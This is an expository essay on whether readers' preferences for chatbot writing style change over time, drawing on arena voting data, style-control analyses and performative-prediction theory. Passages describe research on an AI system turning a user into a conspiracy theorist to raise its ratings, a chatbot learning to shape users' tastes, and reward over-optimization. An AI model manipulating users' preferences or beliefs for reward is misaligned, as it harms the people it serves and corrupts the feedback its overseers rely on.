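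The two kinds of judgement can differ widely for messages of sympathy. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared AI and human replies to people who had asked for support on Reddit. Raters found the replies of three AI models more empathic than the human ones, with average scores of 4.14 to 4.20 against 3.71. But 83% to 90% of the AI replies fitted a single template, compared with 40% of the human ones. The template restates the person's problem and validates their feelings before giving advice. In a second sample, with newer models and replies by Reddit users, it fitted 60% to 83% of the AI replies and 6% of the human ones. The ratings measure how a single reply comes across, and someone who turns to a chatbot every evening may feel differently by the fiftieth reply.

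It is uncertain whether annoyance with "rather than" builds up with repeated exposure. A1 felt that the phrase became more irritating as the number of examples to label grew, an effect called sensitization, but the labels only partly support this. A1 found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. However, all four of the 2019 uses that annoyed A1 were in the second batch, and A1's rate for 2026 uses rose to 17.9% in a later set. A2's rate rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. Another "rather than" in the neighbouring sentences made no difference to either of them.

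If exposure does sharpen the reaction, whether a phrase annoys someone depends on how often they have already read it. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that people who follow recent NLP research have seen the phrase constantly, so a sensitized annotator is as realistic a reader as one who is new to it. A company collecting preference data must similarly choose whether to ask newcomers or people who have used its chatbot every day for a year.

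## Whether blind preferences have changed over time

If people tire of a phrase or learn to associate it with a machine, their choices between answers should eventually change, even if they aren't told who wrote each one. Preferences are nonstationary if people would judge the same pair of answers differently later. The largest public records of these blind choices come from arenas, websites where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots.

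### Four changes that look alike

Suppose an arena compares ornate answers with plain ones in 2023 and again in 2026, and lets voters reject both. In 2023, the ornate answer gets 48% of the votes, the plain one gets 32%, and 20% of voters reject both. By 2026 the ornate answer's share has dropped. Any of four changes could be responsible:

- **A higher bar.** Voters reject both answers 40% of the time, and the ornate answer gets 36% of the votes to the plain one's 24%. Among voters who pick a winner, 60% still pick the ornate answer, as in 2023.
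- **A different ranking.** Voters reject both answers as often as before, but the ornate answer now gets 32% and the plain one 48%.
- **Different raters.** Nobody changes their mind. Newcomers to chatbots pick the ornate answer 70% of the time and experienced users 30%. If newcomers fall from three quarters of the voters to one quarter, the ornate answer's share of the choices falls from 60% to 40%.
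- **Different prompts.** Ornate answers win 70% of the time when visitors ask for a wedding speech and 30% when they ask about a contract. If visitors ask for fewer speeches and more help with contracts, the share again falls from 60% to 40%.

The loss of taste that the five-step argument predicts would require the same people to change their rankings for the same kind of prompt. A change of raters would alter the crowd's preferences over time but no individual's, and a change of prompts would alter neither. A record of only dates and winners would look the same in all three cases.

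A higher bar is different, because a voter can become harder to please while every choice between two answers stays the same.

### An early sign of wariness about "delve"

In the paper that searched national varieties of English for words ChatGPT uses unusually often, Juzek and Ward also tested whether people prefer abstracts containing those words. They had GPT-3.5 write two versions of each abstract, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none, and asked 201 people in India to choose between them. Excluding inattentive participants and implausibly fast answers left 607 ratings. Another 1,215 ratings came from control pairs, in which neither version contained any of the words.

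Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). Juzek and Ward then looked separately at the 15 pairs in which one version had "delve" in its first sentence, as in "This study delves into". In those pairs, participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time, significantly more than half (p = 0.023). In the other 15 pairs, they did so about 48% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.

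Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants were already wary of "delve" or became so during the study. The timing fits, because they selected the 21 words from data downloaded in May 2024, a month after Graham's post. But they decided to split the pairs only after noticing how many abstracts began with "delve", and they did not ask participants whether they associated the word with AI. They also point out that forcing a model to use particular words can spoil an abstract. If a study has nothing to do with exceeding anything, "surpasses" will make its summary worse. This problem may have affected the abstracts beginning with "delve" more than the others.

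For their later study, which measured the 52.4% preference for abstracts rich in AI-favoured words, Juzek and Ward had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded every version containing any of the 21 words from the earlier study, because of the backlash against "delve". From the rest, they picked pairs in which one version happened to contain many of the words favoured by post-training and the other few, so they did not have to force the words in. The 52.4% therefore measures the preference for AI-favoured vocabulary without its best-known examples.

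Even so, one of the remaining words, "nuanced", may have put people off. Participants chose the richer version 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison either. Judging from the percentages, only about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word, so a few weak abstracts could explain the difference.

The two studies suggest that people can like a model's vocabulary in general while disliking its most conspicuous words. This would make sense if readers like a word less once they recognize it as typical of AI. However, the participants in the later study came mostly from Africa, read different abstracts and judged different words. Neither study can show that anyone's preference changed, because nobody rated the same texts twice.

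### Harsher verdicts on models that had not changed

To follow judgements over time, researchers need votes on frozen models, meaning model versions that do not change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used such votes from Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the arena writes a prompt, reads two answers side by side, and votes for one of them, declares a tie or says that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The researchers kept the 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 in which both models were either dated releases, such as GPT-4-0613, or open models with fixed weights. They left out names such as "gemini-pro" because the developer could put a new version behind the same name.

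They describe each vote with q_A and q_B, the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r, the lowest quality the voter will accept.

both are bad, if max(q_A, q_B) < r

otherwise, the answer with the higher q wins

Suppose a voter rates answer A at 6 and answer B at 5, and accepts anything rated 4 or higher. The voter picks A. If the voter's threshold rises to 7, both answers count as bad, although the voter still considers A better.

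For a fixed pair of models, "both are bad" votes can become more common because r rises, or because voters look more closely and find more faults, which lowers q. Chen and colleagues call voters pickier in either case. These votes can also become more common for reasons other than pickier voters, such as harder prompts or a change in how a company runs the model.

The researchers compared votes on each pair of models only with votes on the same pair at other dates, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose for every one of these pairs, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

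Voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this share showed no trend between January and August 2024. The 95% interval for its total change runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, while rejections of both answers rose by about 14 points over the same period.

The results for 2023 are less consistent. The stronger model's share fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, then stayed 4 to 6 points below that level from December onwards. The fall may mean little, because the early votes were few and involved a small set of models. Still, the good evidence for a stable ranking covers only about nine months.

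### Whether the voters, the prompts or the site had changed

Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in ways meant to rule out other explanations:

| Votes compared | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same pair of models, more than a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
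| All votes, adjusted for the prompt and the conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts with a single answer from each model | 1.30 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |

A change of raters cannot explain the whole rise, because individual voters also became harsher. The arena identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people in an office, but a random mixture of people would not produce such a steady increase. Voters who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, so they had presumably formed their standards elsewhere, perhaps by using better chatbots at work.

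Changes in the prompts are harder to rule out as an explanation. The adjustment accounts for each prompt's language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty labels, but the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves, and two prompts with the same labels can still differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues calculate that, under a standard set of assumptions, unrecorded features of the prompts could erase the trend only if a complete description of the prompts explained about twelve times as much of the variation in votes as the recorded features do. Changes to the website don't explain the trend, because rejections also rose in the periods between those changes.

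The most likely explanation is that people's standards rose as chatbots improved. A model drawn from the arena's battles in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, which suggests that higher standards roughly offset the improvement in models.

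Voters seem to adjust their standards slowly. Seeing a strong model did not make them harsher on the next pair. This differs from A1's impression that "rather than" became more irritating from one example to the next.

The rise was also much the same for different models, so Chen and colleagues could correct for it. For each of 18 frequently judged frozen models, they:

1. took all the frozen pairs that did not include the model;
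2. estimated how much the share of "both are bad" votes on those pairs had changed in each month;
3. subtracted these monthly changes from the results for the model's own pairs;
4. measured whatever trend remained.

If rejections on the other pairs rose by 6 points over four months, for instance, a 6-point rise on the model's own pairs would be corrected to zero. The correction reduced the average trend from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month, and the number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 of 18 to three.

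### How a change in taste for style could be hidden

Voters' preferences about style can change even if the ranking of models stays the same. Suppose voters come to dislike ornate words. The stronger model will lose votes in pairs where its response is the more ornate one and gain votes in pairs where its opponent's is. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, its overall share of votes will not change.

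The effect could also be too small to detect in comparisons between whole models, even if voters' reaction to one word changed a lot. Suppose that in 5% of battles the stronger model's answer contains "delve" and its opponent's does not, and that voters become 20 percentage points less likely to choose the answer with the word. The stronger model's overall share of votes would fall by only 1 point, well within the margin of error.

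Dislike of AI style could account for part of the rise in rejections. A voter tired of ChatGPT's manner may see it in both answers and reject both. In the model of the verdict, this would lower q_A and q_B together, leaving the choice between them unchanged. Because most chatbots have similar habits, the reaction would affect most pairs, and the correction by frozen models would remove it. The correction shows that the change was common to the models, but it cannot distinguish higher standards of accuracy from weariness with a common style.

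Researchers would need the text of the answers to tell these apart, and the log doesn't include it. The log also ends in August 2024, four months after Graham's post about "delve" and before magazines made the em dash notorious. The study is strong evidence that people's judgements of chatbots can change over time, but it doesn't show whether their taste in style has changed.

### Which styles still win votes

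Arenas can estimate the appeal of a style when they keep the text. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organization that then ran Chatbot Arena added measurements of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ × Δ )

The strengths are those of the models, and σ again turns a difference into a probability. Each Δ in the sum is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and its γ sets how much that difference adds to A's score. To calculate Δ for length, LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, then standardized the result. Before standardizing, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

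Arenas use this method, called style control, to rank models as if their answers had been equally long and equally formatted. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes similar adjustments in another arena, which also allows for how long an answer takes to load. The values of γ are a by-product of the ranking, but they are what matters for a change in taste. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gave a second set of values for Chatbot Arena:

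| Feature of the answer | γ, August 2024 | γ, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The appeal of length hardly differs between the two analyses. A one-standard-deviation difference in relative length multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.28 in the earlier analysis and 1.27 in the later one. The values for formatting are small in both. But this comparison does not measure a trend, because the later analysis also adjusted for emojis and tone, and neither post gives margins of error or the months the votes came from.

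The results for tone are more surprising, given the complaints about AI writing. A very positive answer beat a neutral one 64% of the time. Wikipedia's editors cite enthusiasm as a sign of AI, but visitors to the arena still favored enthusiastic answers in 2025. The visitors may not have minded a cheerful chatbot, or the cheerful answers may have been better in other ways. LMArena could not tell which, because nobody had varied the tone while keeping the content fixed.

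The fullest recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, an arena the French government opened to the public in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes in which the voter picked a winner, all on French conversations. They measured only the text visible at the moment of the vote. Their full model, which uses the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, includes formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

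Answers with more bold type were still more likely to win. An increase of one standard deviation in bold type was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, which corresponds to a 52.6% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. The figure was 19.0% when Zilinskas and colleagues considered formatting alone, because bold type often appears in long answers, which also tend to win. Headers and emojis were also associated with winning, though less strongly. People associate heavy formatting with chatbots, so these voters either had not learned the association or did not mind the formatting enough to vote against it.

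Varied vocabulary had the strongest reliable association, raising the odds by 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different words in each sliding 50-word window of an answer by 50, then averaging the results. A window with 40 different words scores 0.8. Unlike the same ratio calculated over the whole text, this average does not fall simply because an answer is long.

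The finding concerns only how varied the words are within a single answer, not how ornate they are. A plain recipe that names a dozen ingredients scores high for variety, while a passage that keeps repeating "rich tapestry" scores lower. Technical terms and names also add variety, although the association remained at 13.3% when the researchers left out capitalized words. The finding therefore doesn't show that French voters like the French equivalent of "delve".

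In an analysis of formatting alone, bold type raised the odds of winning the vote by 30.1% when voters had seen one answer from each model, but by only 7.4% after a longer conversation. Voters may tire of bold type as they see more of it. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest instead that bold type helps people navigate an answer, which matters less once they know more about how each model behaves. Users also choose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways.

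These are all associations, and some may reflect careless reading. According to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the platform, some users may vote on superficial cues such as length or formatting without reading both answers carefully. A reader who skims will see bold type but may not notice that a word such as "delve" is repeated.

The Compar:IA figures are also averages over votes collected up to July 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues recalculated their margins of error by drawing whole calendar weeks at random, and the associations with bold type and varied vocabulary stayed clearly positive, so a few unusual weeks probably did not produce them. This check cannot show whether the associations changed over time, since an advantage that shrank steadily from 20% to almost nothing would also have a positive average.

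### When a preference is a guess about the author

Arena voters know that both answers come from machines. Quizzes that put a human text beside an AI text raise a further problem, because the reader may be trying to choose the human one. The newsletter writer Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, discusses such a quiz in *The New York Times*. People who take these tests generally prefer the AI text by a modest margin. Read argues that this may not be a preference for its style at all:

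1. People want to prefer human writing, as experiments with labels show.
2. They have a mistaken idea of how human and AI writing differ, and take smooth prose for human.
3. They therefore choose the smooth text because they think a person wrote it.

As evidence for the second step, Read cites Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, in which participants identified the author correctly 46.6% of the time. That is worse than guessing, so the participants must have noticed some difference between the poems and misread what it meant.

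If Read is right, blind preferences could reverse without any change in how much people enjoy smooth prose. Once readers learn to associate smooth prose with machines, the same wish to choose the human author would lead them to pick the clunkier text. Read thinks this has begun on social networks, where people now mock dashes and "not X, but Y".

However, the figure for poems allows for only a small effect. If readers of paired texts were right 46.6% of the time and always chose the text they believed to be human, they would choose the AI text 53.4% of the time. A larger preference would need another explanation. Porter and Machery propose that non-experts find the AI poems easier to understand, prefer them for that reason, and mistake the difficulty of the human poems for machine incoherence.

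Readers who know that both texts come from AI should still prefer smooth prose if the reason is that it's easier to read, but not if people choose it only because they take it for human. Arena voters are in nearly this position, and they still favour long, cheerful and well-formatted answers. However, none of those features is quite the smoothness Read means.

### The missing comparison across years

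The direct way to look for a change in taste would be to estimate the appeal of each stylistic feature separately for each year. In the formula for style control, every γ would get a date:

P(A preferred to B in year t) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + Σ γ_t × Δ )

If readers like em dashes less once they recognize them as a sign of AI writing, the γ for em dashes should fall after the sign becomes widely known, while the γ for a less well-known AI habit should stay level or fall later. No published analysis appears to have tracked γ over time for a known sign of AI writing, such as "delve" or the em dash.

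*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a similar method to study how scientists judge ideas. Participants rated one control idea and six AI-generated ones in two waves, giving each idea an overall score and scores on eight dimensions. The analysis tested whether the weight of each dimension in the overall score had changed between the waves. Replacing the eight dimensions with stylistic features would test whether taste had changed, with the advantage that the same people judge the same texts twice.

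Some of the necessary Arena data are already public. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) combines two releases of Arena votes that include the answers' text, one from June to August 2024 and the other from April to July 2025, into a sample of 128,317 comparisons in English. Both releases came too late to provide a baseline for "delve", which was already notorious. They are better suited to studying the em dash, because much of the publicity about it appeared in 2025.

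A change in who visits the arena could still easily look like a change in taste, because tastes vary so much between users. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a system choosing among ten models' answers would beat the best single model 54% of the time if it used only the prompt, and 65% if it also used the user's tastes. An analysis by year should therefore follow the same voters where possible, as Chen and colleagues did, and compare similar prompts.

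Models change too. If developers stop newer chatbots from using "delve", the answers that still contain it will increasingly come from older, weaker models, and voters may reject those answers for other reasons. The strength terms in the formula adjust for a model's general quality, but not for every difference between its answers with the word and its answers without it. Frozen models would also help here, because their writing style stays the same.

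A rare word would also require an enormous number of votes. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for distinguishing a preference from an even split:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the distance from 50%, and n is the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting it. For the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward measured, δ is 0.024 and n is about 4,600. Detecting a fall from 52.4% to 50% between two years takes twice as many votes in each year, or about 9,100, because both percentages are uncertain. Only comparisons in which exactly one answer contains the word are informative. If these are 2% of the total, each year needs about 457,000 comparisons, far more than Fradkin and colleagues had for both periods together. Dashes and bold type are so common that a sample the size of theirs might be enough to detect a change in preferences for them.

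## Preferences that react to the model's own output

Preferences are reactive if they change because of the model's own earlier output. If an analysis by year did show that readers had come to like the em dash less, a developer would still need to know why. Readers may have tired of it because chatbots used it so much. In that case, the developer would have caused the change by training on people's earlier preferences, and training on the new ones could cause another change.

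### Telling a reaction from other changes

Suppose a chatbot learns to write ornate prose because its raters like it, and two years later people complain about it. If they are reacting to the chatbot, they would still enjoy such prose had the chatbot never produced it. But their taste would have changed anyway if the cause was magazines making plain prose fashionable. Whether a change counts as a reaction can also depend on whether we consider one model or the whole industry. Chen and colleagues found that standards rose in Chatbot Arena. For the developer of a frozen model, that change came from outside, because the model did not improve and so could not have raised standards by improving. For the industry as a whole, it was probably a reaction to better chatbots.

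The complaints could also arise without any change in taste. If the reward model scores ornate words highly only because they tend to occur in thorough answers, training may produce far more of them than any rater approved. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target (quoted in Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*). A company could check for it by showing raters the old pairs of answers again. If they choose as they did before, their taste hasn't changed and the reward model is at fault.

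A system can also change people's tastes in its own favour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who awards 100 points for each one after that. By the third round, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them has gained by converting him. Retraining on his new preferences would not undo the damage, because he now wants more conspiracy theories.

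Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that maximizes it makes their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Readers' dislike of "delve" lowers a chatbot's ratings, so training gives it no such incentive to put them off the word, and the backlash is a side effect.

Both cases still raise the question of whose preferences should count. Someone may enjoy ornate prose until they learn that it is typical of ChatGPT. No style would be best by both their earlier and later tastes, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. The later taste might reflect a sound lesson about machine writing or a magazine's mistaken advice about dashes, and preference data cannot show which. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should satisfy. Each either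 rewarded undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system could not act in many situations.

### Why success can spoil a style

Read argues that as long as readers want to prefer human writing, they will value whatever style they associate with human authors, even as that style changes. If readers come to prefer clunkier prose and chatbots learn to write it, he thinks their preferences will change again. If he is right, a style loses its value to readers when a model learns it, and no amount of preference data will identify a style that readers will keep valuing.

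This could happen only if developers followed readers' changing tastes. Read suggests they might not, because people who pay for a chatbot want smooth paragraphs for cover letters and book reports, so there is little profit in awkward prose. The argument also depends on readers caring whether a person wrote the text, and many people who ask a chatbot to explain a contract presumably don't.

*Bandwagon, Snob, and Veblen Effects in the Theory of Consumers' Demand* (Leibenstein, 1950) describes a similar reaction among shoppers, and questions the usual assumption that each person's demand is independent of what others buy. The snob effect is a fall in a person's demand for a good because others are buying it, and the bandwagon effect is a rise for the same reason. An ornate phrase could lose its appeal through the snob effect as it becomes common, just as an exclusive coat does when many people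 own one.

Readers' reaction to the phrase may depend as much on who uses it as on how many people do. *Who drives divergence?* (2008) reports seven studies in which people abandoned tastes to avoid looking like members of another group. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment at Stanford in which researchers sold yellow wristbands in one dormitory and, a week later, in a neighbouring one with a reputation for "geeks". A week after students there began wearing them, 32% fewer students in the first dormitory were doing so. Writers who delete "delve" so that nobody mistakes their work for ChatGPT's are doing much the same thing.

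That motive does not apply to chatbot answers that only the user sees. A user who reacts to the phrase there would need another reason, such as being tired of it or believing that it indicates careless work.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning researchers have a general theory of models that alter the data developers later use to retrain them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate it with a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can happen without anyone manipulating anything. For example, if a navigation app recommends an empty road to enough drivers, the road fills up.

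Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises after a company deploys a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on the data that it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Companies usually retrain. They collect data under the current model, find the model with the lowest loss on those data, deploy it and start again. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but a different model might have an even lower loss on its own data.

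Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. Suppose that chance is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the predicted chance exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which is right, since 70% plus a fifth of 25% is 75%. But a prediction of about 83% has the lowest average squared error, 0.183 compared with 0.188. That prediction is too high, since the real chance is then only about 77%, but its error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

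Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data shift for a given change in the model. γ is the loss function's smallest curvature around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the function's slope can change. (This β is unrelated to the β in preference training.) Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero.

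When it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the data are all 1 whenever the model's single parameter is below one half, and all 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the parameter alternate between 1 and 0, although the optimal value is one half. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining does settle, but on the model with the highest performative risk.

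### A worked example with ornate prose

The theory is easier to apply to writing style in a small model. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Let m be how ornate the chatbot's current text is, with 0 for completely plain prose. After reading this text for a while, people want a level of a − b × m. The number a is the level they want after reading only plain text, and b is the strength of their reaction. The developer retrains on the newest preference data and matches the desired level exactly:

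next m = a − b × m

The text stops changing when m = a − b × m, which gives m = a / (1 + b). Each round multiplies the distance from this point by −b, so the text alternates between the two sides of it and gets closer only if b is below 1. This is Perdomo and colleagues' condition for squared error, where γ and β are equal and b takes the place of ε.

The table follows three chatbots that start with plain prose. All three have a resting point of 0.6.

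| Version | Weak reaction (a = 0.9, b = 0.5), newest data only | Strong reaction (a = b = 1.5), newest data only | Strong reaction (a = b = 1.5), running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 1.5 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.586 |

With the weak reaction, the distance from 0.6 halves each time. With the strong reaction, the chatbot alternates between ornate and plain prose forever. People who have read only plain text want a level of 1.5, but once they get it, the level they want drops to −0.75. A negative level means they dislike ornate prose so much that even plain text doesn't quite satisfy them. The developer supplies 0, the plainest level possible, and after a while people want 1.5 again.

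Each version matches the latest data as closely as possible but stops suiting people once they have read it for a while, even though the developer measured their preferences correctly.

Farmers can fall into the same cycle. When pork is expensive they breed more pigs, and the resulting glut lowers the price, so they breed fewer. Economists call this the cobweb model. This cycle also happens because farmers act on the latest information, the current price, and ignore how everyone's response will change it.

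### How older data can stop the swings

In the table's last column, the developer keeps some of the older data. It trains on a running average that gives the newest data a weight of w and the previous average a weight of 1 − w:

next m = (1 − w) × m + w × (a − b × m)

Each round now multiplies the distance from the resting point by 1 − w(1 + b). The text settles if this number is between −1 and 1, which requires

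w < 2 / (1 + b)

For b = 1.5, the limit is 0.6. With a weight of 0.5, each retraining after the first multiplies the distance from that limit by −0.25, so the swings soon die out. The first retraining still jumps to 1.5 because there is no older preference data to include. This calculation uses the full desired level of −0.75. If the data could not record levels below zero, the sequence would be 0, 1.5, 0.75, 0.563, which also approaches 0.6.

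Training only on fresh data gives those data a weight of 1, which is over the limit. A company that responds to a backlash by discarding its old data can therefore keep the swings going. The old data are out of date, but they include the preferences of people who were not overloaded with ornate prose, which the newest data lack.

Economists found the same remedy for cobweb markets. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, shows that a market in which people choose between several forecasting methods may be stable if one of them is free and puts enough weight on past prices.

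Khorsandi and colleagues prove a more general result about averaging the data from the last two versions of a model. Retraining on the newest data alone can fail once the reaction reaches a strength of 1 on their scale. Averaging guarantees that the model settles up to a strength of about 1.155. The improvement is small because the guarantee must hold in the worst case their assumptions allow. In the example with ornate prose, averaging works for any b below 2.

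Too much weight on old data can make the text settle at the wrong value. *Memory, market stability and the nonlinear cobweb theorem* describes a forecasting rule that gives the oldest prices the most weight. Under this rule, the market always converges, but usually to the wrong price. If the developer facing the strong reaction gave each new set of data half the weight of the one before, the text would settle at about 0.67, when its readers wanted 0.50.

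The best weight also depends on why preferences changed. If fashion outside the chatbot permanently lowers the level people want, and they do not react to the chatbot at all, using only fresh data corrects the text in one round. A weight of 0.5 would still leave a quarter of the error after two rounds. Son and colleagues' method of giving recent choices more weight suits this case. A developer therefore needs to know whether its own model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem for data streams.

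### Why restraint can beat the raters' choice

Even when the text settles, it may be more ornate than is good for the people reading it. So far, the example has assumed that people care only about how closely the text matches the level they want. Suppose they also get more pleasure from ornate prose when their taste for it is stronger. If t is the level they currently want, which is a − b × m, let their enjoyment be

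t × m − m² / 2

For any given t, enjoyment is highest when m equals t, so retraining still leads to the resting point of 0.6 when a is 0.9 and b is 0.5. Enjoyment is 0.18 at that point, but it would be about 0.20 at a level of 0.45, because people keep more of their taste for ornate prose when they see less of it. In general, the optimal level is a / (1 + 2b), while the resting point is a / (1 + b).

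When the level is 0.45, people want 0.675, so raters would choose a slightly more ornate answer whenever they saw one. Each choice would accurately reflect what the rater wanted at the time, but a developer who followed those choices would miss the better level and leave everyone enjoying the chatbot less.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click but makes users trust the site less. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead always shows the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But planning further ahead can also make manipulation worthwhile, since converting Bob produced a net gain only from the third round. A chatbot trained to plan ahead would learn not to overuse a phrase, but it might also learn to shape users' tastes so that they never tire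 of the phrase.

Competition gives each company less reason to limit ornate words. If readers' taste depends on all the chatbot text they see, a company that uses fewer of these words mostly benefits its rivals, because readers remain more tolerant of the words when rivals use them. If four equal companies each maximized their own users' enjoyment, the level in this example would be 0.55, not far below 0.6.

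A developer would also have to know b, and nobody appears to have measured it for any feature of a chatbot's style. In a simulation in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025), the model makes extreme predictions at random for four rounds, and its provider then estimates such a response from the results. A chatbot company could similarly give some users very ornate answers and others very plain ones for a few months, then see what each group prefers.

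### Readers who don't forget

The least realistic assumption in the example is probably that readers regain their full appetite for ornate prose after a single plain version. Perdomo and colleagues' theory requires a given model to produce the same data whenever a company deploys it, but arena visitors judged frozen models more harshly as time went on. Someone who has learned to recognize "delve" as ChatGPT's word is also unlikely to unlearn that after one plain version. In early 2026, for instance, podcast speakers were still using the word less than Yakura and colleagues' comparison predicted.

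If people reacted to the most ornate text they had ever seen, the chatbot in the strong-reaction case would go from 0 to 1.5, return to 0, and stay there. This would be a single backlash rather than a cycle, and a developer who expected a cycle might bring the old style back too early.

The swings also shrink when readers learn slowly. Suppose people's impression of chatbot prose moves only halfway towards the current version in each round, so that it averages the current version with their previous impression. Even if the developer uses only fresh data, the strong reaction then gives 0, 1.5, 0.375 and 0.656, the same values as when the developer averages the data.

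The time between versions therefore matters. People have less time to react to each version if a company retrains every month rather than every two years, so retraining on fresh data could be safer when it is frequent. The steady rise in rejections at Chatbot Arena suggests that at least some judgements change gradually. Khorsandi and colleagues mention an extension of the theory, by Brown and others, in which the data depend on the population's previous state as well as on the model. In that extension, retraining still converges if the population is not too sensitive.

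The linear reaction is another simplification. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* notes that a linear response approximates any response when the effect is weak. The approximation is poor for a jump from plain prose to 1.5, so the predicted endless swings are less reliable than the predicted gradual approach to 0.6.

Treating ornateness as a single number also limits the developer to making the style more or less ornate. Real readers can turn against one phrase and still enjoy another, and developers can replace a known sign of AI with one that nobody has noticed yet. The style might then change without ever returning to the old phrase, as Read expects.

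### When familiarity makes people like a style more

The example also assumes that people react against what they read. But people can also come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, a tendency psychologists call the "mere-exposure effect". In Yakura and colleagues' picture-guessing game, players came to favour the chatbot's words, which is consistent with this effect.

In the model of ornate prose, b is negative when readers are attracted to the style. With a = 0.9 and b = −0.5, the level of ornateness goes 0, 0.9, 1.35, 1.575 and approaches 1.8. If b is below −1, it grows without limit. Averaging in older preference data remedies a strong backlash, but it only slows the growth caused by a strong attraction.

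Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse this kind of attraction. In each round of their model:

1. a generator produces several candidates;
2. users pick one, usually the one closest to their current taste (with two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry model);
3. the developer retrains the generator on the chosen candidates;
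4. users' taste moves a small step towards the average of the new output.

If the developer trains only on the chosen candidates, an item with a large enough initial advantage eventually takes over, and users' taste becomes fixed on it. Many end points are possible, depending on how the process starts. If the developer mixes in a large enough share of fixed reference data, such as human-made examples, the process has only one end point, however it starts.

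Wei and colleagues tested this on an image generator with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes. The share of images showing aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. But when 90% of the training images in each round came from a collection equally divided among ten subjects, the generator kept producing all ten in roughly equal shares.

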